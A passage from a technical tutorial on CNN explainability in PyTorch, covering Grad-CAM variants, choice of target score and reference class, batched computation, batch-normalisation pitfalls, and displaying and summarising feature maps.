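|---|---|---|---|---|
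| Grad-CAM++ | .22 → .27 | .37 → .51 | .15 → .07 | .47 → .65 |
| LayerCAM | .28 → .29 | .52 → .55 | .30 → .27 | .58 → .64 |
| Score-CAM | .24 → .29 | .37 → .54 | .41 → .50 | .34 → .35 |
| ShapleyCAM | .44 → .49 | .42 → .57 | .28 → .09 | .42 → .48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | .42 → .37 | .51 → .44 | .28 → .19 | .39 → .36 |

Refinement raised the score in 13 of the 20 cases. It made Guided Grad-CAM worse on every model, and on Swin-Tiny it helped only Score-CAM. One possible reason is that a single bad map can ruin the product. Cai's results suggest that gradient-based maps are poor at some Swin layers, and Score-CAM is the only one of the five methods that doesn't use gradients.

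The gains in the table don't show that RefineCAM beats ordinary Grad-CAM on the last layer, because the starting maps come from the shallowest stage, where these methods do badly. ARCC also gives higher scores to compact maps, which multiplication tends to produce. In a smaller test on 100 images, replacing the product with its Nth root lowered the Grad-CAM++ score from .63 to .57. Taking a root doesn't change the order of the pixels, and the perturbation part of ARCC depends only on that order, so the difference must come from the other parts. It seems best to view a refined map alongside the last-layer map, not in place of it.

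### Logit, probability or difference

The score can be any single number computed from the model's output. For a classifier, it is usually the logit of a class, the class's probability after softmax, or the difference between two logits. The original Grad-CAM uses logits, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) reports that some implementations use probabilities.

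In code, the choice takes one line:

```python
z = model(image)[0]                  # logits for one image
c, d = z.topk(2).indices.tolist()    # top class and runner-up

logit = z[c]
probability = z.softmax(dim=0)[c]
difference = z[c] - 0.6 * z[d]

difference.backward()                # or one of the other two
```

The gradient of a probability depends on every class. If z stands for the logits, p for the probabilities and A for an activation, the gradient for class c is:

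∂p_c/∂A = p_c · Σ p_k · (∂z_c/∂A − ∂z_k/∂A), summed over all other classes k

Suppose a model gives "beagle" a probability of 0.6, "basset hound" 0.4, and the other classes almost nothing. The table shows made-up gradients for three channels. The fifth column repeats the calculation for a model that gives "beagle" a probability of 0.999.

| Channel responds to | Beagle logit | Basset logit | Beagle probability at 0.6 | Beagle probability at 0.999 | Beagle logit − 0.6 × basset logit |
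|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fur | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Square muzzle | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.144 | 0.0006 | 0.56 |
| Short legs | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.144 | −0.0006 | −0.28 |

Fur has the largest effect on the beagle logit but no effect on the beagle probability, because it raises both logits equally. Its effect on the probability depends on the rival class. If the other 0.4 of the probability belonged to "school bus" and fur had a gradient of −0.2 for that logit, fur's gradient for the beagle probability would be 0.24 × 1.1 = 0.264. The probability map for the same dog could therefore change if there were a bus behind it.

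At 99.9% confidence, the gradients are 240 times smaller. Rescaling the heatmap corrects for this until the probability is so close to 1 that rounding errors distort the gradients. Cai describes a photograph that ResNet-18 labelled "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit floating point. The heatmap for the logit correctly highlighted the animal, but the heatmap for the probability did not.

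Using the logarithm of the probability doesn't help much. For a given image, it only divides all the gradients by the class probability p_c, and rescaling the map removes that factor. Lerma and Lucas tried it and found hardly any difference for Grad-CAM. Cai instead adds the logit to the log-probability, so the logit still contributes a gradient when the log-probability's gradient vanishes.

Logits have a different weakness. Adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, even if the amount depends on the image. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a VGG19 network this way, adding ten times the sum of the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer to every logit. The model's predictions stayed the same, but its Grad-CAM maps for logits highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class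 was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The maps for probabilities didn't change. A full difference between two logits would also be unaffected, since the added amount cancels, but subtracting only 0.6 of the second logit leaves 40% of the added amount in the score.

This was a deliberate attack. In ordinary training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) should shrink anything that the final layer adds equally to all 1000 classes, but it doesn't remove what similar classes have in common, such as the fur in the example.

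Tests on real images tend to favour probabilities when several classes compete. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, used a VGG-16 bird classifier and images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the areas that Grad-CAM marked as supporting a class, then measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. For the top class, the share rose from 0.71 to 0.75 with logit maps and to 0.86 with probability maps. For the second class, it rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with logit maps and to 0.76 with probability maps. The measure compares two classes, which suits the probability maps.

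*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested models with planted triggers, where the true evidence is known. CAM methods again did better with probabilities, but the gap shrank as the number of classes grew.

A class's logit is a reasonable default score for finding what supports that class. The difference between two classes' logits is better for finding why the model ranked one above the other, and it doesn't vanish when the model is confident.

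The user also has to pick the class. Cai argues for the predicted class, because the aim is to explain what the model did, including its mistakes. When ResNet-18 labelled a tiger shark "hammerhead", the map for "hammerhead" highlighted the tail, which suggests that the tail may have caused the error. When the model is wrong, a map for the true class can also be useful, but it explains the score of a class the model didn't predict.

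### Maps that barely change with the class

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether heatmaps change when the target class changes. They took 1,000 random validation images for each model and dataset and kept those that the model classified correctly. For each image they made one map for the top class and one for the runner-up, then measured what percentage of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps shared. Two random maps would share about 5% of those pixels. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%, which is a lenient threshold.

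These are the p-values for models trained on ImageNet, where a value below 0.05 is a pass:

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

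The five existing methods failed in 10 of 20 cases, and on ResNet-50 only Score-CAM passed.

DenseNet's good results depended on the layer. Williamson and colleagues first used its last convolution, but when they switched to `norm5`, the normalisation layer before pooling, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed. They attribute the earlier results to sparse, class-specific channels, since fewer than 20 were active per class on average. But this convolution has only 32 channels and the classifier uses 1,920, so a map made from it leaves out nearly all the evidence and may be inaccurate even if it differs between classes. In torchvision's DenseNets, `features[-1]` selects `norm5`, so anyone following the usual advice gets the less class-sensitive maps.

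The maps for the top two classes can look similar even when the method is working correctly, because those classes are often similar themselves. With two breeds of dog, for example, the same fur can raise both logits. At ResNet-50's last layer, Grad-CAM's weights match the classifier's own weights up to a constant, so matching maps mean that the two logits depend on the same locations. Neither map explains why the model chose one breed over the other.

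Shared evidence is a less convincing explanation for similar maps when the objects are in different places. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) describes an image containing a zebra and an elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network using its own set of rules, gave almost the same map for both animals.

### Subtracting what the classes share

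CASE is also the name of the remedy that Williamson and colleagues propose. It finds the three classes that the model most often confuses with the target on a validation set, and averages the gradients of their logits. If g is the target's gradient and h is this average, CASE removes the part of g that points in the direction of h:

g′ = g − (g · h) / (‖h‖² + ε) × h

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. With the beagle as the target and the basset as the only rival, the fraction is 0.92 / 1.46 = 0.63. The new weights are 0.33 for fur, 0.56 for the muzzle and −0.30 for short legs.

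*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a difference between logits as the score, z_c − γ·z_d, where d is a class similar to the target class c and γ sets the strength of the comparison. By default, γ is 0.6 and the method averages the results for the three most similar classes. An earlier paper, *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020), adapted Grad-CAM to the question "Why P, rather than Q?"

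The two remedies are closely related, as Finer-CAM's weights in the last column of the beagle table show (0.36, 0.56 and −0.28). Both subtract a multiple of the rival's gradient. Finer-CAM fixes the multiple in advance, while CASE calculates it for each image. The subtraction has to come before the final ReLU. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting one finished heatmap from another gave noisy results.

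CASE passed the overlap test on all four models, but it removes what the test penalises. Hiding the brightest 5% of pixels in each heatmap is a more independent check. On ResNet-50, this lowered the model's confidence by 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, which is not a significant difference. On VGG-19, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE (0.132). Williamson and colleagues also list Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG-19, but its drop in their table is smaller than CASE's, at 0.102.

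Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on classifiers for birds, cars, aircraft and fish. They hid the 5% of pixels with the highest heatmap values and measured how much further confidence fell for the target class than for the most similar class. Using Finer-CAM with Grad-CAM raised this difference from 0.174 to 0.192 on a set of 525 bird species, and from 0.101 to 0.112 on the CUB bird dataset. The share of the heatmap inside the bird's bounding box in CUB also rose from 0.58 to 0.63. A standard deletion test, which considers only the target class, showed almost no difference. The improvement is modest and mostly in telling similar classes apart.

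### Choosing the reference class

A difference map depends on which class is subtracted. For a yellow bird, Zhang and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest, but the three most similar species are also yellow. Using the same image and prediction, comparing the bird with each of those species in turn highlighted the wing, the head and the back.

The choice of which class to subtract also affected the results. On the 525 bird species, subtracting the second-ranked class gave 0.198, the third gave 0.178, and the fourth gave 0.174, which was no better than plain Grad-CAM. The second-ranked class had an advantage because the measure compares the target with its closest rival.

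Subtracting the average score of all the other classes avoids having to choose one for comparison, but Eriksson and colleagues found that the resulting map was nearly identical to the ordinary one. Weighting the other classes by their probabilities works better, and the gradient of a class's probability already does this.

For a particular confusion, the reference should be the class confused with the target. Otherwise the runner-up is a natural choice, but it can change from image to image, which makes the maps hard to compare. The classes in CASE's confusion table stay the same for a given target but may be unrelated to the image. Williamson and colleagues found little difference between using one, three, five or ten of these classes.

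Difference maps can also fail. According to Zhang and colleagues, Finer-CAM often doesn't help when the model's prediction is wrong, and it may add nothing when no other class closely resembles the target. Showing the ordinary logit map next to the difference map makes these cases easier to spot.

### What to report with a heatmap

Eriksson and colleagues reproduced most of the numerical results in the 2022 paper they reviewed, but their heatmaps had much larger negative areas. They suspected a difference in how the maps were drawn, but couldn't check because the paper didn't describe it. The paper also gave the size of the changes made to the images in one experiment as 0.001, but the correct value was 0.003.

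To make a heatmap reproducible, a report should give:

- the model, the exact name of its weights, and the resizing and cropping of the image
- the full name of the layer, and whether the values come from before or after its ReLU
- the attribution method, the library version and any smoothing
- the score, the class, and whether that class is the predicted or the true one
- for a difference, the reference classes, the rule for choosing them and the value of γ
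- whether the map keeps negative values, and the methods for enlarging, scaling and colouring it

The name of the weights matters because `DEFAULT` in torchvision can point to different weights after an update. Smoothing also matters because it changes the map. For example, pytorch-grad-cam's `aug_smooth` setting combines maps from flipped and brightened copies of the image.

All of these details fit in a caption: "The maps show Grad-CAM for torchvision's ResNet-50 (IMAGENET1K_V2 weights, standard preprocessing), computed at the output of layer4 after the final ReLU. The score is the logit of the predicted class, beagle (162), minus 0.6 × the logit of the runner-up, basset (161). Negative values were removed, and each map was enlarged to 224×224 with bilinear interpolation, divided by its maximum and displayed in viridis colours. The maps were made with pytorch-grad-cam 1.5.7, without smoothing."

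## Running images in batches and displaying feature maps beside them

Debugging a classifier usually means looking at many images, such as every duck that the model got wrong. Processing them in batches is much faster, but the maps for one image must not depend on the other images in its batch. Each map must also stay matched to its image file, and its colours must be comparable across images.

### Preparing the images

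PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* warns that there is no standard way to prepare an image, and even two sets of weights for the same network can need different steps. For example, Torchvision's older ResNet-50 weights use images resized to 256 pixels instead of the newer weights' 232, so objects look about 10% larger in the crop. Calling `weights.transforms()` returns the correct preprocessing for each set of weights.

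The last step of the preparation is normalisation, which subtracts a fixed mean from each colour and divides by a fixed standard deviation. According to PyTorch, these are 0.485 and 0.229 for red, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this step, a red value of 0 has the same effect on the network as a normalised 0.485, and a value of 1 the same effect as a normalised 0.714, so the input is in effect a pale picture with very little contrast.

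Skipped normalisation is easy to miss because the predictions often remain sensible. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a tutorial for pytorch-grad-cam, omits the step, and its ResNet-50 still ranks "remote control" and three kinds of cat highest for a photograph of cats and remote controls. But the heatmaps explain the scores for the unnormalised image, which may differ from those for a normalised one.

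### One backward pass for the whole batch

This listing runs a folder of pictures through ResNet-50 and gets the feature maps and gradients for each one:

```python
from pathlib import Path
import torch
from PIL import Image
from torchvision.models import resnet50, ResNet50_Weights

class Pictures(torch.utils.data.Dataset):
    def __init__(self, folder, prepare):
        self.paths = sorted(Path(folder).rglob("*.jpg"))
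        self.prepare = prepare

    def __len__(self):
        return len(self.paths)

    def __getitem__(self, i):
        picture = Image.open(self.paths[i]).convert("RGB")
        return self.prepare(picture), str(self.paths[i])

weights = ResNet50_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V2
model = resnet50(weights=weights).eval().requires_grad_(False)
data = Pictures("photos", weights.transforms())
loader = torch.utils.data.DataLoader(data, batch_size=32)

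captured, records = {}, {}

def save_maps(module, args, output):
    output.requires_grad_(True)              # start recording here
    captured["maps"] = output

handle = model.layer4.register_forward_hook(save_maps)
try:
    for images, paths in loader:
        logits = model(images)                            # (B, 1000)
        classes = logits.argmax(dim=1)                    # one per image
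        total = logits.gather(1, classes[:, None]).sum()  # one number
        maps = captured["maps"]
        grads = torch.autograd.grad(total, maps)[0]       # (B, 2048, 7, 7)
        maps = maps.detach()
        # combine maps and grads into heatmaps here
        averages = maps.mean(dim=(2, 3))                  # (B, 2048)
        for path, k, row in zip(paths, classes.tolist(), averages):
            records[path] = (k, row)
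finally:
    handle.remove()
```

A backward pass has to start from a single number, so the code picks one logit per image and adds them up. Write z_j for the chosen logit of image j and A_i for the feature maps of image i. The gradient of the sum is:

∂(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_B)/∂A_i = ∂z₁/∂A_i + ∂z₂/∂A_i + … + ∂z_B/∂A_i

In evaluation mode, an image's logits depend only on that image. Every term on the right is therefore zero except ∂z_i/∂A_i, the gradient that a separate backward pass for image i would give.

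Taking the mean of the logits instead of the sum would divide every gradient by the batch size. Rescaling each heatmap removes this factor, but the raw values would still depend on the batch size, and the last batch is often smaller than the rest.

A user in the forum thread *Vectorized autograd.grad for class activation maps* instead computed the gradient of every output with respect to every input in the batch. For a batch of five, the result had two batch dimensions because it included the effect of each image on every other image's scores. A reply explained that these cross-image entries are all zero if the model treats the images independently, so the user can keep just the diagonal. For ResNet-50's last maps, the full result for a batch of eight would need about 26 GB, and seven-eighths of the entries would be zeros. The gradient of the sum takes 3.2 MB but covers only one class per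 image.

The listing also saves memory during the forward pass. Normally PyTorch keeps every layer's intermediate values for the backward pass, which in ResNet-50 takes over 80 MB per image, or about 2.7 GB for a batch of 32. Here the weights are frozen and the images don't require gradients, so PyTorch records nothing until the hook turns on gradients at layer4. This works as long as the next operation doesn't change the layer's output in place.

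### Matching classes to images

Libraries differ in how they assign a class to each image. Fernandez's TorchCAM accepts either a list with one class index per image or a single index for the whole batch.

pytorch-grad-cam pairs the user's list of targets with the images in order. If the list is too short, the pairing stops without an error. A batch of eight images with one target gives one normal heatmap and seven blank ones, because the other images' gradients are all zero. This mistake is easy to make because the example on PyPI has one target and a comment that the input can contain several images. If the user leaves the targets out, the library uses each image's highest-scoring class, according to *Introduction* (Gildenblat and contributors, 2021), a page of its documentation.

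MONAI 1.2.0 has a bug in its Grad-CAM code that is harder to see. If the user doesn't choose a class, the code finds the predicted class for each image, but then selects all of those classes for every image. In a batch with a beagle and a school bus, each heatmap is computed from the sum of that image's beagle and school bus logits. The heatmaps look normal, but they change when the other images in the batch change. Running one image at a time avoids the problem.

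Batches are also useful for comparing classes on one picture. The user repeats the picture once per class and gives each copy a different target.

### What goes wrong in training mode

ResNet-50 has 53 batch normalisation layers, which do the rescaling between convolutions. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* gives the formula for each channel:

y = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

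The network learns γ and β in training, and ε is a tiny constant. In evaluation mode, the layer uses a stored mean and variance. In training mode, it calculates them from all images and positions in the current batch, so each image affects every other image's output.

This breaks the argument for summing the logits. In a simplified example, a layer only subtracts the batch average, and the result is each image's score. If two images have values of 4 and 2, raising the 4 to 5 raises the average by 0.5, so the first score rises by 0.5 and the second falls by 0.5. The sum doesn't change, so the backward pass returns a gradient of 0. With a stored average, the gradient would be 1.

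Only the normalisation layers between the target layer and the logits can mix gradients between images. There are none after layer4, so even in training mode its gradients still equal the class weights divided by 49, but its feature maps are wrong. The earlier check on the single-image listing would still pass, because it only tests the steps after layer4.

Training mode also changes the model. Each forward pass moves the stored statistics a tenth of the way towards those of the current batch:

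new = 0.9 × old + 0.1 × batch

Suppose a channel's stored mean is 0.50 and the user's images have a mean of 0.10. One batch moves the stored mean to 0.46, ten batches to 0.24, and 22 batches to 0.14. Switching to evaluation mode afterwards doesn't restore the old values, and saving the model keeps the new ones. To get the old values back, the user has to reload the original weights.

Turning off gradients doesn't prevent any of this. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* describes evaluation mode as completely separate from the settings that disable gradients, and PyTorch's *inference_mode* warns that the user must still call `model.eval()`. Freezing the weights doesn't help either, since the stored statistics are not weights.

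Published examples often leave out the call to `model.eval()`. *Visualizing Feature Maps from VGG16 and ResNet50 in PyTorch* (Cerar, 2025) runs ResNet-50 on one photograph under `no_grad` but in training mode. The batch normalisation layers therefore use the statistics of that photograph alone, and they stretch a channel that barely responds to it to the spread of a normal response. The displayed maps can differ a lot from the ones the model would use to classify the picture. The article's VGG-11 has no batch normalisation, so its maps are unaffected.

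pytorch-grad-cam switches to evaluation mode itself, and MONAI does so for each pass and then restores the previous setting. With other code, it's worth running this check before registering any hooks:

```python
assert not any(m.training for m in model.modules())
images, _ = next(iter(loader))
with torch.no_grad():
    together = model(images)
    alone = torch.cat([model(x[None]) for x in images])
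print(torch.allclose(together, alone, atol=1e-3))
```

The first line checks every module because one part of a network can be put back into training mode. The rest compares each image's logits from the batch with its logits when processed alone. The two sets should be the same apart from small rounding differences.

### How much memory the maps take

A 32-bit number takes four bytes, so an image's maps at layer1 take 256 × 56 × 56 × 4 bytes, or about 3.2 MB. Each later stage halves this, because it has twice as many channels but a quarter as many positions:

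| Stage | Values per image | Per image | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | 802,816 | 3.2 MB | 160 GB |
| layer2 | 401,408 | 1.6 MB | 80 GB |
| layer3 | 200,704 | 0.8 MB | 40 GB |
| layer4 | 100,352 | 0.4 MB | 20 GB |

50,000 is the size of ImageNet's validation set. Saving the gradients as well would double these figures.

Appending each batch's output to a list, as the data-loader example in *Intermediate Activations* does, can easily use up memory. The example captures the outputs of three ResNet-18 layers, which together take about 1 MB per image, so 50,000 images would need about 50 GB. If the model is on a GPU, the stored outputs stay in GPU memory.

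It's usually better to reduce the maps inside the loop and keep only the result. These are some options for layer4:

| What to store | Values per image | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| All maps in 16-bit numbers | 100,352 | 10 GB |
| The average of each channel | 2,048 | 0.4 GB |
| One heatmap, 7×7 | 49 | 10 MB |
| One heatmap, enlarged to 224×224 | 50,176 | 10 GB |

The enlarged heatmap takes 1,024 times as much space as the small one but contains no more information, so it is better to store the small one and enlarge it only for display. Storing its values as 16-bit numbers keeps about three significant digits, which is plenty for a picture.

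Channel averages are useful for searching for images, such as the 20 with the strongest response in channel 500. Only those 20 images then need another forward pass to get the full maps. Each heatmap needs to be stored with the class, its logit, and the heatmap's highest value before any rescaling.

### Keeping maps with their files

A data loader with `shuffle=True` returns the images in a new random order on each pass. The loop in *Intermediate Activations* uses a shuffled loader and saves neither file names nor labels, so the maps can't be matched to their images afterwards. Running the loader again to collect the names doesn't help, because the order changes.

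The `Pictures` class above avoids this by returning each image with its path, so the loader shuffles them as a pair. The full path is safer than the file name alone, since many datasets have a `0001.jpg` in every folder, and a dictionary keyed by file name would keep only the last one.

Mismatched maps can be hard to notice. Photographs tend to have their subject near the centre, so the heatmap for one dog photo often looks reasonable on another. Rerunning the model on a few random files and comparing their logits with the stored ones will catch the error.

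### Showing the picture that the model received

A figure should show the preprocessed image rather than the original file. The standard crop for the newer ResNet-50 weights covers only the middle 72% of a 640×480 photograph's width, so stretching the heatmap over the whole photograph would shift evidence at the crop's left edge by 88 pixels.

To display the prepared picture, the user has to undo the normalisation by multiplying each colour by its standard deviation and adding its mean. Cerar does this and then limits the values to the range from 0 to 1. PyTorch's *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021) normalises as a separate step and keeps a copy from just before it. If the user forgets to undo the normalisation, the plotting library clips the values to that range. Original red values below 0.485 become 0 and those above 0.714 become 1, which gives a dark picture with garish colours.

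This function shows a picture next to some of its feature maps:

```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

mean = torch.tensor([0.485, 0.456, 0.406])[:, None, None]
std = torch.tensor([0.229, 0.224, 0.225])[:, None, None]

def show(image, maps, channels):         # (3, 224, 224), (2048, 7, 7), list
    picture = (image * std + mean).clamp(0, 1).permute(1, 2, 0)
    top = maps[channels].max().item()    # shared by all the maps shown
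    fig, axes = plt.subplots(1, len(channels) + 1)
    axes[0].imshow(picture)
    for ax, c in zip(axes[1:], channels):
        ax.imshow(maps[c], vmin=0, vmax=top, interpolation="nearest")
        ax.set_title(f"{c}: max {maps[c].max().item():.2f}")
```

### Choosing which channels to show

Layer4 has 2,048 maps for every picture, which is too many to look through. Cerar shows the first 64 channels of each layer, which is a quarter of layer1 but only 3% of layer4. The order of the channels has no meaning, so the first 64 are as good a sample as any other, and using the same ones each time lets readers compare pictures.

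Showing the strongest channels is better for seeing what the network responded to in one picture, but the selection depends on how "strongest" is defined. A channel with the value 1 at all 49 positions ranks above a channel with a single 12 and zeros elsewhere by average (1 against 0.24), but below it by maximum (1 against 12). Ranking by average therefore favours broad textures, while ranking by maximum favours small details.

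Showing the strongest channels also makes the layer's maps look clearer than they typically are, since these channels tend to produce clear, compact shapes. A random sample, with the seed reported, better represents a typical channel.

### Scaling the colours

To turn a map into colours, most code uses min-max scaling, which sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1:

scaled = (x − min) / (max − min)

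The user can apply this to each channel alone or to all the channels together. The choice makes a big difference, as these made-up channels show:

| Channel | Lowest value | Highest value | Highest value, scaled alone | Highest value, scaled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear response to an ear | 0 | 8.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Almost empty | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Same response everywhere | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 0.625 |

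When scaled alone, the almost empty channel looks as strong as the one that responds to the ear, although its highest value is 400 times smaller. With a shared scale, it looks empty. The channel with a value of 5 everywhere looks blank when scaled alone. Its formula gives 0/0, but Cerar adds 0.00001 to the denominator, which makes the result 0.

Matplotlib's `imshow` scales each image separately unless the user sets `vmin` and `vmax`, so by default brightness isn't comparable across a grid of feature maps. Separate scaling is still useful for seeing the shape of a weak response, as long as the figure shows each map's highest value. With a shared scale, one extreme value can make everything else dark, but setting `vmax` to the 99th percentile often fixes this.

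The same problem affects heatmaps, since most libraries scale each one separately. Suppose the heatmap for "beagle" has a peak of 6 and the heatmap for "school bus" on the same photograph has a peak of 0.03. Both will have a bright red area, so the second heatmap seems to show where the model detects a bus.

Some libraries change the values in other ways. MONAI's default scaling inverts them, mapping the highest value to 0 and the lowest to 1, so the least important areas look hottest in the usual colours. TorchCAM applies tanh(2x) before fusing LayerCAM maps from several layers. This turns 0.5 into 0.76 and 1 into 0.96, so a location with half the credit of another can look almost as strong.

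If a map has negative values, min-max scaling moves zero. In a map that runs from −2 to 6, zero becomes 0.25, and the colours no longer separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. A colour scale that is white at zero and covers the same range on both sides keeps them separate. Captum's plotting function has a `sign` setting that shows the positive values, the negative values or both.

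### Enlarging and overlaying a map

A 7×7 map must be enlarged 32 times in each dimension to cover a 224×224 image. Nearest-neighbour enlargement repeats each value in a 32×32 block. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring values, which looks much better but suggests more precision than the map has. Between a cell of value 1 and a neighbour of value 0, the interpolated values fall smoothly over 32 pixels. If the user outlines everything above 0.5, the outline runs halfway between the two cell centres, regardless of where the object's edge is. Bicubic interpolation can also produce values above the map's maximum or below its minimum.

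A 7×7 map is too coarse to trace a dog's ear, so an outline that closely follows one is either a coincidence or the result of combining the map with something sharper, such as guided backpropagation.

An overlay blends the coloured map with the picture, often in equal parts. This shows where the bright areas fall, but the picture's own colours affect the result, so a medium value looks stronger over snow than over dark fur. *Model Understanding with Captum* shows the original next to the overlay and a version that hides everything outside the positive areas. Adding the plain map with a colour bar would let readers check the values, and displaying that map in blocks would show its real resolution.

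### What smoothing changes

Smoothing options usually make a heatmap look better by changing the calculation behind it, so the smoothed map explains something slightly different.

Setting `aug_smooth=True` in pytorch-grad-cam makes six versions of the image by multiplying the original and its mirror image by 0.9, 1 and 1.1. If the image is already normalised, the multiplication changes its contrast around the average colour. The library computes a heatmap for each version, flips the mirrored ones back, and averages all six. This takes six times as long as computing a single heatmap.

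According to PyPI, the effect is to centre the map better around the objects. Part of this may come from cancelling an alignment error. The 7×7 grid is displayed about 16 pixels too far right, and in a mirrored copy the shift is to the left, so the average has no horizontal shift. The vertical shift remains because none of the versions is flipped vertically.

The library scales each map before averaging, so a version with very weak evidence counts as much as the others. If the user doesn't specify a target class, the library also picks the top class separately for each version. When the model scores two breeds about equally, the average can mix maps for both, so it's safer to specify the class.

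The other option, `eigen_smooth=True`, replaces the weighted sum of the feature maps with their first principal component, the pattern that accounts for the most variation among them. According to the PyPI page, this removes a lot of noise. It can also remove real evidence, such as a second object that activates different channels.

Smooth Grad-CAM++ adds random noise to the image instead. Fernandez's version uses four noisy copies by default, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in normalised units, or about 17 of the 255 brightness levels. It averages the squares and cubes of the gradients over the copies, but the last step uses only the gradient from the final copy. The map therefore changes from run to run unless the user fixes the random seed.

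SESS, another option in pytorch-grad-cam, resizes the image to several scales and computes a heatmap for each of many overlapping patches. It then combines the heatmaps, giving more weight to patches with higher scores. This helps with small or repeated objects, but the network never processes those patches separately when it classifies the whole image.

### Summarising all channels without choosing a class

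Two methods reduce the thousands of channels to a few maps without using a class. Both treat the layer's output as a table X with one row per position and one column per channel, so X is 49 × 2,048 for layer4.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of channels that varies most across positions, using a list of weights v whose squares sum to 1. The summary map is Xv, computed after subtracting each channel's average from its column of X. Eigen-CAM uses the first component as a heatmap.

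Suppose two channels have values of 4 and 2 at each of two positions on a dog, and 0 and 0 at each of two positions on grass. Subtracting each channel's average leaves (2, 1) for the dog and (−2, −1) for the grass. The best weights are 0.89 and 0.45, which give 2.24 on the dog and −2.24 on the grass.

The weights −0.89 and −0.45 are an equally good solution, but they give a map that is bright on the grass. PyPI lists a variant called SegEigenCAM that corrects the sign. With plain PCA, it helps to compare the map with the average of all channels and flip it if the two disagree.

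Eigen-CAM needs only a forward pass, but its map is the same for every class. According to PyPI, it has "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results". A map that picks out the main object will look right for most photographs, whether or not that object affected the score. EigenGradCAM multiplies the activations by the gradients before finding the first principal component, so its map depends on the class.

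Cerar uses the first three principal components as the red, green and blue of a single picture. Areas with similar colours have similar activations, so you can quickly see how a layer divides up an image. But each component is scaled separately, so a minor third component gets as much colour as the first. The components also differ between images, so red may mean fur in one picture and sky in the next. Fitting one PCA to positions from many images makes the colours comparable.

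Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates X as a product WH, where W and H contain no negative numbers. Each row of H is a pattern of channels, often called a concept, and the matching column of W is a map of that pattern's strength at each position. Because W and H have no negative numbers, patterns can be added but not subtracted. If a position showing a dog has activations (4, 2), one showing grass has (0, 3), and one showing both has (4, 5), two patterns describe all three positions exactly. The method needs non-negative activations, such as those after a ReLU.

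pytorch-grad-cam calls this Deep Feature Factorization. According to *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, it names each concept by running the final classifier on its row of H. The target layer therefore has to come just before the classifier. The tutorial uses four concepts and displays the top two classes for each.

```python
from sklearn.decomposition import NMF, PCA

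X = maps[0].flatten(1).T.numpy()                   # (49, 2048)

pca = PCA(n_components=1).fit(X)
eigen_map = pca.transform(X).reshape(7, 7)
print(pca.explained_variance_ratio_)               # share of the variation

nmf = NMF(n_components=4, init="nndsvda", max_iter=500)
concept_maps = nmf.fit_transform(X).T.reshape(4, 7, 7)
concept_logits = model.fc(torch.from_numpy(nmf.components_).float())
```

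The probabilities attached to concepts don't mean much. Doubling a row of H and halving the matching column of W leaves the product unchanged, but it roughly doubles the concept's logits, which makes the classifier seem more confident. The user also chooses the number of concepts. A dog that is a single concept when there are two may split into head, legs and fur when there are eight.

For PCA, the printed share is the fraction of the variation between positions that a single map captures. If the first component accounts for 30%, its map leaves out the other 70%.

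### What a feature map shows about the picture

A bright area in a feature map may have little effect on the prediction. Suppose one of ResNet-50's final channels has an average of 2.0 and a weight of 0.01 for "beagle", and another has an average of 0.3 and a weight of 0.5. The first adds 0.02 to the beagle logit and the second adds 0.15, even though the first map is much brighter. A channel in an earlier layer has no single weight for "beagle", because its effect depends on all the layers after it.

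It's also hard to tell what a channel responds to. The usual method is to collect the images that activate it most and look for something they have in common, but a channel can respond to several unrelated things. One channel in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If the nine images that activate it most all show cats, someone might call it a cat detector and then misread its response to a car.

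Looking at images from the middle of the channel's range as well as the top helps to find these other causes. The strongest images also depend on the dataset. About 120 of ImageNet's 1000 classes are dog breeds, so dogs will appear among the strongest images for many channels that respond to something more general, such as fur or round dark spots. Even when every image contains a wheel, the channel might be responding to the road underneath. Editing the wheel out of a few images tests this more directly.

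A bright area's position is also an uncertain guide to which pixels produced it. Each position in layer1 can depend on at most 2.4% of the picture. In layer4, the receptive fields are so large that 36 of the 49 positions can depend on every pixel, and even the top-left corner can depend on 91% of them. Luo and colleagues found that pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have much more influence, but this may not hold for a given channel and picture.

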